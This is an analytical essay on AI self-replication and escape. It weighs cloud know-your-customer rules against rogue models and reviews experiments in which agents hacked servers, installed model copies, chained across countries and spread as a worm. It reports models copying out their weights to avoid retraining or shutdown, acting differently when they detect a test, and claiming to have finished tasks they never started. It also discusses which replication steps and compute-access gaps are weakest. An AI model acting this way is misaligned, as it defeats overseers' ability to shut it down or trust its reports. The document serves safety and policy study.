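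That leverage can work slowly, as the case of Megaspeed suggests. In 2024, American officials began investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, had broken export rules. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the officials asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. In November 2026, cabinet members were still arguing about whether the Commerce Department had acted too late. Investigators have to build a legal case, so the delay may be reasonable, but an escaped copy could do a lot in two years.

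### Rules outside the United States

China is already closer to universal identification. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to collect real identity information from users of many online services, and the big Chinese clouds routinely verify customers before renting them servers. Chinese providers may therefore know their customers fairly well, though an American takedown request would carry less weight in China than anywhere else.

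European law doesn't have a direct equivalent. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies mainly to companies that develop, supply and use AI systems. The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud companies to manage their own security risks. It also requires organizations that register internet domain names to verify who holds them, but it doesn't require cloud companies to verify who is renting a server. Britain doesn't seem to require this either.

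### How the American rules fit an escaped copy

These rules were written mostly out of concern about foreign hackers and about China training advanced models, so they fit an escaped model poorly.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Customers it concerns | Would it cover 64 H100s used for inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | Apparently unfinished | Foreign customers of American providers and their resellers | Identity checks yes, training reports no |
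| Gottheimer's bill, January 2026 | Not law | Foreign customers of American providers | Yes |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | Foreign users of controlled chips | Depends on the rules that followed |
| Cloud Security Act, June 2026 | Not law | Any suspected of misuse | Only if the provider chose to report |
| BIS export rule, November 2026 | In force | Companies from China and similar countries, using data centers abroad | No, far below the threshold |

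An escaped model would need a modest amount of inference capacity, and might get it through an American person or company that either helped willingly or didn't know who was behind the arrangement. The measures in the table would do little to prevent this. Even if Congress and the Commerce Department completed all of them, an American company renting eight servers would mostly face whatever checks its provider chose to make.

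Legitimate businesses may make it harder for cloud providers to recognize an escaped model. A commenter on *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a 2024 forum post, imagined a company that sells AI services and lets its AI take over more and more of the work of renting servers and starting new copies. The company stays in charge and can shut down any copy that misbehaves. To a provider, an escaped model renting servers through a front company could look almost identical. If many companies let agents manage their cloud accounts, a provider can't treat an account as suspicious just because no human ever seems to use it.

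There is still a good case for checking every customer. If a copy has to wait a week for approval at each provider, it spreads more slowly. Checks also leave a record, so a developer that discovers in March that its weights were exfiltrated in January can have investigators go through two months of payments and logins, if somebody kept them. Finally, checks give the provider someone to contact. If the named customer doesn't exist or has never heard of the account, the provider has a strong reason to switch the machines off.

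Checks should also reduce the number of people willing to lend their name to an anonymous buyer, since they may worry much more about doing so if investigators can trace the account to them. This would not help against a copy that deceives its helper.

Stolen accounts are a harder gap to close. Even if a provider perfectly verifies who opened an account, it may not know who is using it. Its records would identify a real customer with a good history instead of the thief. OpenAI's models used stolen credentials in the July 2026 incident, although they were breaking into servers, and no one has shown that they were looking for a place to put their weights.

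The real customer is probably the best protection here, because they have to pay the bill. A small company would notice an extra $175 to $382 an hour fairly soon, though a very large one might not. The provider can also look for logins from unfamiliar places or sudden changes in what an account rents, so the 2024 proposal's login records and warning signs would be useful both before and after an account is opened. But activity on a busy account changes all the time, and a provider that freezes a good customer's servers by mistake may lose the customer.

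### Egan and Heim's scheme

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a different kind of identity check in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They wanted the US government and cloud companies to set a threshold of computing power high enough to exempt most customers. Providers would verify the identity of customers above it, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim expected the threshold to need adjusting as technology changed, and they wanted other countries to adopt compatible rules so that customers couldn't avoid the checks by renting abroad.

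Some see renting chips as easier to control than selling them. Once a chip has been exported, the government can't easily get it back, but a provider can cut off a rented one at any time or limit how much of it a customer uses. This is also the strongest part of the hosting argument, since a provider with good information could act within minutes.

Egan and Heim designed their threshold to catch companies training frontier models, so it would miss a single running copy of a model, which uses far less computing. The Biden administration's order on AI set its reporting threshold for most training runs at 10²⁶ operations. At full speed, 64 H100s would need about 50 years to perform that many. A threshold low enough to include them would also cover a great many ordinary businesses, which Egan and Heim wanted to avoid.

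A threshold for this purpose should probably be based on memory instead, because a copy has to fit its weights into the chips it rents, and a provider knows exactly how much memory each customer has. A rule might require a stricter check for anyone renting, say, 2 TB or more of connected accelerator memory. That would cover the 5-trillion-parameter model whether it ran on 64 H100s or 24 B300s. It would miss smaller models, and it would cover more honest customers every year as chips gained memory. Somebody would have to decide whether to keep the threshold and check more people, or raise it and let larger models through.

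### Whether AI agents could be denied chips

The forum post that prompted the comment about AI-run companies also started an argument about whether an agent with its own money could be kept from getting chips. Segerie (2024), who wrote the post, thought a lot depended on whether a model could pay for its own cloud GPUs. If a GPU costs a dollar an hour and a model running on it can reliably earn more than that, the model can pay for another copy, and the number of copies grows. He expected the growth to level off eventually, but thought the result could resemble a virus that people never quite get rid of.

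One critic thought this was overrated. The critic argued that agents would have to live "at the fringes of human society" and keep dodging people who wanted to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also need to improve as fast as the leading AI companies, with much less computing power. The more work they did, the easier they would be to detect. The critic conceded that it would be hard to stop agents from making money through crime, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing.

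Another participant disagreed about the last step, arguing that denying agents legitimate computing would mean policing everyone who buys or rents a server with eight H100s, which could be very difficult. The participant guessed that a large model might need eight to twelve such servers, close to the worked example here. The critic had also suggested that if governments could coordinate on a big slowdown of AI development, they could also coordinate on denying rogue agents computing. The participant replied that denying it completely might be much harder than the slowdown, partly because the agents would have a vast amount of fairly skilled labor, an advantage no human organization has had.

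A quick calculation favors the second participant, at least for a single copy. Suppose 20 providers could each rent out eight suitable servers, and each independently turns away a disguised copy 90% of the time. The chance that all 20 do so is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

Each provider would have to block the copy about 99.5% of the time for there to be a 90% chance that all of them keep it out. Providers could do much better by warning each other, since one failed attempt would then alert the rest. The consortium in the Commerce Department's proposal might have helped them share those warnings.

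A third participant took a position between them, arguing that rogue agents of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down completely, even with a serious global effort, because too many chips are already in circulation and some countries would have looser rules. But this participant doubted that the agents would get even 5% of the world's GPUs, because governments and companies could deny them most of the supply. The agents' position would also worsen as people handled new and better chips with more care.

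This seems the most plausible of the three, and it also explains much of the disagreement. The critic was mainly thinking about whether agents could become a major power, which would take enough hardware to attract attention. The others were asking whether anyone could get rid of the last few agents. Customer checks are much better at keeping agents from growing than at eliminating them, because renting 10,000 chips requires negotiating with someone and renting 64 may not.

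A shrinking share of the world's chips doesn't necessarily mean that a group of agents can do less, though. If the world's stock keeps growing about 2.6-fold a year, a group with a fixed amount of hardware would lose about 60% of its share every year. It would fall further behind the leading companies, but it could still run as many copies as before, and perhaps more if it found ways to run them efficiently.

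Another commenter argued that an escaped copy would struggle to pay its rent. Companies that legally run AI agents would compete for the same customers and chips until selling AI services earned little more than the cost of the computing, and these companies would probably have newer models. The argument is fairly strong for a copy that does honest work, but weaker for one that turns to crime, where the legal companies don't compete. It doesn't apply to a copy that uses somebody else's account and never pays.

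Participants also disagreed about how hard people would try to find autonomous AI systems. One estimated a roughly 60% chance that humanity would respond cautiously to autonomous AI, including by hunting down every such system. Customer records would make the search easier, but only if providers wanted to check them, and nobody currently pays them to do so.

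## Experiments in which models copied themselves to other servers

Identity checks and billing records matter only if a model can get far enough to open an account or take over a machine. Researchers have tested this directly since early 2025. In three sets of experiments, models installed working copies of themselves on other machines with no human help. But these were fairly small models whose weights anyone can download, the researchers had prepared the machines, and in nearly every case the researchers had told the models to replicate.

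### Replication in pieces

*RepliBench*, a set of tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, divides replication into four skills: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing the model on new machines, and keeping the copies running without coming back under human control. Its 86 tasks are grouped into 20 families. In one family, a model has to sign up with a cloud provider. In another, it has to install a copy of a model and an agent program on other machines, and the copy then has to do the same.

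The models worked in a sandbox, and the institute simulated cloud providers, payment companies and other outside services where it could. It tested the steps of replication separately, so no model had to complete the whole sequence. The institute reasoned that a model that can't do every step probably can't replicate, so low scores would be reassuring. High scores would be less conclusive, because a model might complete each step separately and still fail to combine them.

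The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 of the 20 families, and 9 of them in their hardest versions, according to the abstract of *RepliBench*. Passing meant having a better than even chance of at least one success in ten tries. If each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

which reaches 50% when *p* is only 6.7%. A model could therefore pass by succeeding about one time in 15. Whether that is good enough depends on what a failure costs. A model that fails to open an account can try another provider, but one that fails to copy guarded weights may set off an alarm and never get a second try.

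The models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, choosing a machine of the right size and making cryptocurrency payments. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely, and the institute concluded that they would have trouble using ordinary financial services without human helpers. It expected scores on this check to rise substantially, because image generators had improved since the tests. The models could get weights past simple protections but struggled with more realistic ones and with setting up lasting deployments from scratch.

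The scores could understate the models' abilities, because some failures may not have been due to a lack of skill. Models claimed to have finished tasks they had never started, refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, or left out parts that seemed unethical.

### Later scores from the same tests

The institute published newer results in December 2025. For the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it compared models on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute also gave the best score for each skill in the third quarter of 2025:

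| Skill | Best score |
|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | 80% |
| Obtaining computing power | 84% |
| Installing copies on new machines | 46% |
| Keeping copies running | 70% |

Models were better at getting computing power and money than at installing and maintaining copies. As a very rough illustration, suppose these scores were independent chances of getting through each stage. The chance of getting through all four would be

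0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70 ≈ 22%

This isn't a forecast, because the top scores may belong to different models and a model that is good at one stage is probably good at the others. Still, a series of fairly good scores can mean a poor chance of completing every stage, and installation was clearly the weakest.

The tasks are simplified versions of the real ones, so the 80% for obtaining weights doesn't mean that a model could take its own weights from Anthropic or OpenAI four times out of five. The AI Security Institute thought current models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in order without being noticed. In a companion article, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it added that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to on its own.

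The institute reported scores by skill, so they don't show whether models had got better at identity checks in particular. It also doesn't seem to have published scores for any model released in 2026. That is a serious gap, because models have improved a great deal in the year since, and another group later found the fastest progress in installation.

### Copying to a machine within reach

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University tested replication from start to finish in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They gave 32 models the same general-purpose scaffolding and asked each one to replicate itself, without telling it how. Each model had ten tries. A try counted as a success only if a separate copy of the model and its agent program was running on the target machine and answering requests.

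Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. The smallest of these had about 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. Success rates generally rose with size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. However, each model had only ten tries. A model with a true success rate of 25% would fail all ten about 6% of the time, so a few of the other 21 models may also have been able to do it.

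These results seemed to contradict tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in which the companies' own, generally stronger models could do only a few of the important subtasks. Pan and colleagues complained that the companies hadn't described their scaffolding in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Scaffolding does affect performance, but the tasks probably differed in difficulty too, since the companies also tested skills that the Fudan models didn't need.

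The team used open-weight models because only a model with access to its own weights can make an independent copy. A copy of an agent that runs on GPT-o1 would still depend on OpenAI's servers. But the study can't show whether a model could get past a developer's weight security, because the models' weights were already public and nobody was guarding the files.

The models also already had access to the target machine. It had basic software installed and belonged to the researchers' own test environment, where no one would charge for its use or shut it down. The models' task was closer to routine system administration than to an escape. A model that can do it may not know how to copy itself out of a secured network or find somewhere to run afterward.

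The study is still useful evidence about installation, which takes many steps and goes wrong easily. The models had to find out what they consisted of, work out what was missing from the new machine and recover from errors. Some attempts also succeeded in harder versions with missing software, restricted networks or too little disk space. But model size may matter more than any of these obstacles. The largest model in the study takes up about 246 GB at two bytes per parameter and fits on four H100s, whereas the 5-trillion-parameter model in the earlier worked example takes up 5 TB at one byte per parameter.

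### Breaking into the target first

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026), Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, removed one of the Fudan study's main shortcuts. It told agents to break into another server and install a working copy of a model there. The agents had no login for the target. They had to find its weakness, take control of the machine, copy the weights and software across and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

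The researchers gave the agent a good deal of help. They provided the target's address and let the agent run commands without human approval. The weights were on the starting machine in a form the agent could simply copy, and the target had enough GPU memory and disk space for them.

| Model doing the work | Weights it copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
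|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

As the second column shows, Claude Opus 4.6 and the other Anthropic and OpenAI models copied Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, rather than themselves. The researchers chose this setup because those models can't reach their own weights through the service used in the experiment. The Claude or GPT model stayed on its usual servers throughout and sent its instructions from there, so its developer could have stopped a run at any point by cutting off the model's responses.

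Qwen3.5-122B, the open model that Opus 4.6 installed, was also much less capable than Opus 4.6. It succeeded 19% of the time in the same test, compared with 81% for Opus 4.6. If a frontier model started an outbreak this way, the copies continuing it would therefore be only as capable as the open model it had installed.

Air and colleagues had only about 36 usable runs each for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so the 95% range for the success rate is wide, at roughly 65 to 90% for Opus 4.6 and 20 to 50% for GPT-5.4. The published percentages also exclude refusals, which makes a large difference for GPT-5.4 because it refused in 46 of 82 runs. Excluding them makes sense if the worry is a model that tries to copy itself without being asked, since it would have no request to refuse. Refusals do hinder criminals who want to use a model as a tool, but not very reliably, since the Qwen models' refusals depended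 partly on how the researchers described the task.

The share of runs in which Claude Opus got a working copy running rose from 6% to 81% over three releases between May 2025 and February 2026. Almost none of this rise came from getting better at breaking in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, Opus 4.5 in all 37 and Opus 4.6 in 35 of 36, and they got a working copy running in 2, 6 and 29 runs respectively. The models improved at copying and installing, the stage where the best model in the AI Security Institute's tests had scored only 46% a few months earlier. Even if that score still represented the best models in late 2025, it was probably out of date by the following spring.

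Like OpenAI, Anthropic has given replication less weight in its safety policy. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3 protections, then downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the ASL-3 capability thresholds in 2026.

### The chain across four countries

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They first tried one step at a time with Qwen3.5-122B, starting each step from a copy that an agent had already installed. Each step had a different target, and the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. If the steps were independent, a model would complete all three in a row about one time in a thousand.

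A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, did complete a chain across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave it a single instruction on the first machine. It broke into the second, installed itself there and passed the instruction on to its copy, which did the same to the third, and so on to the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human involvement, and then the researchers stopped the run. The distance between the machines added little difficulty, because a network connection to Finland works much like one to the next room. The researchers had also set up each machine so that it led to the next target. At the 33% success rate in the main test, three successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time, so the run shows that such a chain is possible but not that it is likely.

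A model could still spread with a low success rate. At rates between 6 and 19%, a copy needs between 5 and 17 attempts on average to produce another. If failed attempts have no consequences for the copy, its spread depends mostly on how many suitable targets it can reach before somebody removes it.

Suitable targets are scarce, and this is the most direct link between these results and the hosting argument. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 GB and needs two H100s, while Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single A100, an older data center chip. Air and colleagues note that few internet-facing servers have such hardware. They think finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable enough would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, though they didn't test this. They expect the bottleneck to ease as GPUs become more common and capable models get smaller.

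### How realistic the targets were

Most criticism of the Palisade study concerns its targets. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" in comments to The Guardian, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He thought the research was valuable but that the results might look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring.

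Air and colleagues concede much of this. Each target had one planted weakness that was easy to exploit and none of the defenses a real company would normally add. Each also stored login details where an intruder could find them, which real applications rarely do. The researchers reply that their main contribution is to show what happens after a break-in, and that models are getting better at breaking in anyway. That is a reasonable defense of the installation results, but it means the 81% can't be used to estimate how often a model would succeed against a random server.

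Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also doubted that such copying would go unnoticed. They expected that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. Air and colleagues are less optimistic, because companies that work with AI move large models around all the time. They also note that a new copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median company takes 10 days to discover an intrusion. Both sides could be right, depending on the organization. A 119 GB transfer would stand out at an accounting firm, but such a firm is unlikely to have two H100s. Large transfers look normal at the organizations that have suitable hardware.

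One of those experts, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos couldn't currently replicate itself because it needs too much hardware. That is true of servers like the ones Palisade used, but if outside guesses about the size of Mythos are correct, two servers with Nvidia's B300 chips could hold it at one byte per parameter. A copy could rent such servers more easily than it could find them by breaking into machines at random, so it would again face the cloud providers' checks.

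### A worm that thinks on other people's hardware

A computer worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Traditional worms carry a fixed set of attacks and stop spreading once everyone has repaired the flaws they rely on. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built one that uses a language model to work out a new attack for each machine. The team, mainly from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, chose an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one 80 GB A100 GPU, and didn't train it further.

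The worm ran on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smaller devices. In 15 seven-day runs, it took control of 23.1 machines on average and installed itself on 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. Some runs reached a seventh generation of copies. The worm also used published security notices to get into machines through flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended.

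Over all 15 runs, 954 attempts produced 306 new copies, a success rate of just under a third. But every copy went on attacking independently, so when one copy failed against a machine, another would soon attack it and might try something different.

Most of the worm's copies did not include a model. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU. On the others, the worm installed only its small agent program, which sent requests to a model running elsewhere, so on average at least 15 of the 20 copies had no weights of their own. An agent could spread in much the same way while its model stayed on a developer's servers, but the worm's model was supposed to run on captured machines inside the same network, so no AI company could cut it off.

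Even on the five machines with GPUs, the main experiment didn't require the worm to get the model running. Guan and colleagues had only 30 GPUs and wanted to run several networks at once, so they used a shared pool of GPUs to answer all the worm's requests. They tested model installation separately on machines with real GPUs, where the worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). They believe the shared pool didn't inflate how far the worm spread, since a copy that failed to set up a model could use an existing one, but that it may have made the spread look faster.

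The worm also had ready-made software for copying its agent program, without which the model kept making mistakes when it tried to set itself up on unfamiliar machines. Using this software, the worm installed itself on 88% of the machines it had taken over. That figure isn't comparable with those from Pan's and Air's teams, who left much more of the installation to the model.

As in the Palisade study, the targets were easy. Every machine had at least one known kind of weakness, and none had antivirus software, an active firewall or intrusion detection. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore don't show whether the worm could find a few weak machines in a well-protected network or survive once defenders were looking for it. They deliberately did nothing to help the worm hide, and they withheld many details of how it works.

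*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rates the experiment as stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly. It judges that ordinary measures (dividing up networks, isolating infected machines, canceling stolen passwords and repairing flaws) would still block the worm's paths. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who knew the work but was not directly involved, was more alarmed. He called it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* and wanted researchers to develop countermeasures as fast as possible.

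The worm partly weakens and partly supports the hosting argument. A model that fits on one chip doesn't need a hyperscaler, and Guan and colleagues estimate that companies have bought millions of GPUs of the types they used. A worm like this pays nobody for computing, so it would never appear in a cloud provider's customer records. Zhou and Freeman have since gone further, with tests on household devices that have no data center chips. But the worm's network was concentrated much like the AI industry, with most copies depending on a few machines with GPUs. A defender who found and disconnected those machines would presumably leave the remaining copies without a model, unless they could reach one outside the network.

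### Whether a model would try

In Jan Leike's terms, all these studies mainly measure models' ability to replicate when somebody wants them to, not their inclination to do so. The AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of models replicating spontaneously by the end of 2025, even as the models' scores rose.

Models have also tried to copy themselves when faced with shutdown or retraining. In one of the Fudan team's additional scenarios, a model learned during an unrelated task that people meant to shut it down, and in some runs it copied itself without being told to. Air and colleagues also cite a 2024 study led by Ryan Greenblatt, who had proposed the upload limits earlier that year. In that study, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents describing how it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then took steps to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials,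 compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The researchers designed these artificial situations to bring out such behavior, so the results are evidence that the inclination can appear but give little idea of how often it would in normal use.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) argues that a high success rate at replication can also be a poor guide to risk. The study tested more than 20 agents on realistic jobs that put them under operational pressure, and measured how often and how severely they replicated beyond what the situation required. One agent did so in every trial and another in none, a difference that their success rates didn't reveal. This isn't escape either, because an agent that makes too many copies of itself on its employer's machines is a nuisance the employer can presumably stop. But it suggests that trouble could start in a more ordinary way, with a model making extra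 copies because they help with its work rather than to escape.

Relying heavily on the lack of spontaneous attempts would be risky, because some models in the institute's tests noticed that they were in a simulation and changed their behavior. A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test.

### The links nobody has tested

The evidence that models can carry out the steps of an escape is strongest for installing and starting a copy on a suitable machine. Three teams have observed models doing this, and the best of those models succeeded most of the time. There is also good evidence that models can break into poorly secured machines. Renting hardware under a false identity has been tested only in simulations, and the published results on identity checks come from models that are now badly out of date.

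None of these experiments had a frontier model remove its own guarded weights and find hardware able to run them. The institute came closest to testing removal, but it used stand-in weights and simplified security. In the other studies, the weights were public or lay unprotected on the starting machine. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, the agent downloaded the model from the internet instead of copying it from the starting machine, which isn't possible when a developer has kept the weights private.

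The experiments differ from a real escape in model size almost as much as in security. The 119 GB that Palisade's agents copied would take 20 minutes to send at 100 MB per second, while 5 TB would take 14 hours. In the Fudan, Palisade and worm experiments, every copy fitted on one machine, and often on one chip. A 5-trillion-parameter model needs several servers with fast links between them, and the copy would have to get them working together. Models may well be able to do this, given how quickly they have improved at simpler installations, but none of these studies tested it.

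Defenses should be strongest at the steps that haven't been tested. A model that fails to install itself on a hacked server can try again, but one that sets off an alarm inside its developer's systems may lose its access. The high scores come from tasks where models could easily retry and nobody was watching, so we can't assume a model would do as well at the first step of an escape.

A developer could test that first step more realistically by having a model try to move a dummy file as large as its weights out of a faithful copy of the company's systems. OpenAI's attacks on its own offline environments were a step toward such a test, but no company seems to have published results from trying to move terabytes out.

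## Small models that can run outside data centers

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so there are no guarded weights to exfiltrate. If the model is also small, it may not need a data center to run. In a study for Anthropic published on October 12, 2026, Zhou and Freeman concluded that small models may be months away from replicating on cheap household devices.

In one of the two main experiments, the researchers themselves got a model working on real TV boxes. In the other, an AI agent spread a different model across imitation Android devices. No model copied itself onto a real TV box in either experiment.

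### A model split across 15 TV boxes

The researchers used TV boxes to test whether very cheap hardware could run a fairly capable model. They bought 15 off-brand Android boxes for about $55 each, or $825 in total, and used them to run a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. The model's weights take up 13 GB at half a byte per parameter, but each box has only 4 GB of memory, so each ran a small piece of the model. People did all the setup, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

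Together, the 15 boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 500-token reply would take more than 21 minutes. Epoch AI's minimum acceptable speed for users, 35 tokens per second, is about 90 times faster. A malicious program could run more slowly than a customer would accept, but at this rate it would write only about 34,000 tokens a day. The boxes also shared one local network. Boxes in different homes would have slower connections, and their owners would sometimes unplug them.

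Criminals already control devices like these in bulk. 量子位 describes Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that included more than 2 million of them at its peak, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. Zhou and Freeman calculated that a network of that size, split into groups of 15 devices, could run about 133,000 copies of the model and produce 80,000 tokens per second in total, comparable to 40 H100s. That total doesn't match the measured speed of 0.39 tokens per second per copy, at which 133,000 copies would produce only about 52,000.

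Both totals are tiny by data center standards. Epoch AI estimates that one GB200 rack can produce at least five times as many tokens per second while running a model with nearly 40 times as many parameters. At October's price, anyone could rent 40 H100s for about $110 an hour. Household devices could therefore run a great many copies of a small model, but each copy would do very little work. Hosting concentration still limits how much computing power a small replicator can gather, even if it does almost nothing to stop one from existing.

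### Spreading across eight emulated devices

In the second experiment, the researchers built a firewalled network of eight cloud machines, each running software that imitated an Android device. They planted a worm on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and get a working AI model running on each. The most successful open-weight model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, according to Lambert's timeline in *Open Language Models* (2026).

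Four successes in five trials are good evidence that GLM-5.2 can do this under the conditions of the test, but five trials are too few to estimate its reliability precisely. The result is compatible with a true success rate from about 28% to 99%.

GLM-5.2 was too big to run on the emulated devices, so it directed the worm from a separate server, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) points out. The model it installed on the devices was Llama 3.1 8B, an older and much weaker one with 8 billion parameters, rather than a copy of itself. In Palisade's experiments with Claude and GPT models, a strong model likewise installed a weaker one. Turning off GLM-5.2's server would have stopped the worm, so the experiment had a central off switch, which Zhou and Freeman warn a real replicator would lack.

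Even the smaller model would use all the memory of a real TV box, because 8 billion parameters take up 4 GB at half a byte each. A copy would have to use a smaller model, compress this one further or split it across several boxes. Each option would make the copy less capable or slower.

None of the other open-weight models the researchers tested completed the whole sequence. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do several in a row. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will catch up with GLM-5.2 around the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

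### Strange hardware and notes from earlier copies

Household gadgets use many different chips and operating systems, so malware written for one kind of device often fails on another. Zhou and Freeman tested whether a small model could adapt to unfamiliar devices on its own by having Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, try to install Llama 3.1 8B on nine types of hardware. Qwen succeeded on eight of them.

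The nine types included a Mac, a gaming GPU and a small circuit board for robotics and similar projects, so the test was more about varied hardware than cheap hardware. Still, a model small enough for a laptop can now do at least some of the installation work that the best models struggled with in the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, though those tests were probably harder.

The researchers also tested whether copies could learn from one another. After each attempt, the next copy received its predecessor's notes on what it had tried and what had gone wrong. The first generation set up a working model 45% of the time. Later generations, over six in total, succeeded 61% to 84% of the time, even though the model's weights stayed the same.

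That improvement would matter a lot to a replicator, which dies out if too many of its attempts to set up new copies fail. If each attempt were independent, a 45% success rate would give three successes in a row about 9% of the time, and an 84% rate would do so about 59% of the time. The improvement also weakens one of Leike's reasons for expecting escaped models to fall behind, because copies can improve by using a text file of lessons, without the many accelerators that training needs. However, notes can't make a small model as capable as a large one, and the improvement was on a single task that the copies repeated under similar conditions.

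Advice from a far stronger model was less useful than the notes. According to 量子位, the researchers let Qwen3.5-9B query Claude Opus 4.8 when it got stuck, but this didn't help because the small model couldn't produce useful questions.

### Kurtzer's objections

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, criticized the study on X the day after it appeared. According to Nolan, Kurtzer's main complaints were that the researchers' testing software had started the AI programs, that the instructions had explicitly told them to spread, and that the target machines were "deliberately left unauthenticated", so getting in required no login. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it showed no self-replication, hacking or agency.

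The worm in the emulated network didn't have to defeat any protection, so Zhou and Freeman call their result an upper bound on success in the real world. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that they removed some security steps. But assuming a device is unprotected is more realistic for an off-brand TV box than for a company server. Kimwolf's operators got into some 2 million devices without, as far as anyone has reported, needing a capable AI model.

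A weaker objection is that the model was told to spread, so the experiment can't show whether a model would replicate on its own initiative. That question is important for a private model, because its developer decides who may use it and for what. It matters much less for a public model, because only one of the many people who can download the file has to give the instruction.

Kurtzer's strongest point is that no model replicated itself. The model making the decisions ran on a server and installed a different model on other machines. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, an AI researcher, and Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology news site The Register raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and called the study a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

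The two sides disagree more about the headline than the results. Zhou and Freeman write that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). They have shown that the hardware can run a model, that small models can do many of the steps, and that a larger model can do all of them if the target devices are easy to break into. Their warning depends on small models soon matching what GLM-5.2 did. That seems plausible given how quickly small models have improved, but it is a forecast, and real devices may also be harder to spread across than emulated ones.

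An experiment by Adrian Saxton shows how far from useful a model that fits on one cheap device can be. He put a 768 MB version of Google's Gemma 3, with 1 billion parameters, on the small computer that controls some of his house. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could operate. It followed the rules, but it turned "about a third" into 33 and tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist. This was one person's work over one evening, but a model of that size is a long way from managing a computer worm. It is also roughly the size that runs comfortably in 4 GB of memory alongside the device's other tasks.

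### Three kinds of model, three kinds of protection

A small open-weight model doesn't need large hardware, so the hosting argument's first condition fails, and the other three then mostly fail too. Hundreds of millions of people or more own suitable devices. Most would never notice a slow background program on a TV box, and no cloud company would have a record of it.

Weight security doesn't apply to a model whose weights are public. There is no private file to guard, no upload limit to get past and no developer's off switch for a copy to escape. Copying such a model is strictly replication, not self-exfiltration. A worm that runs on the model wouldn't need to carry the weights between machines if it could download them again from a public website.

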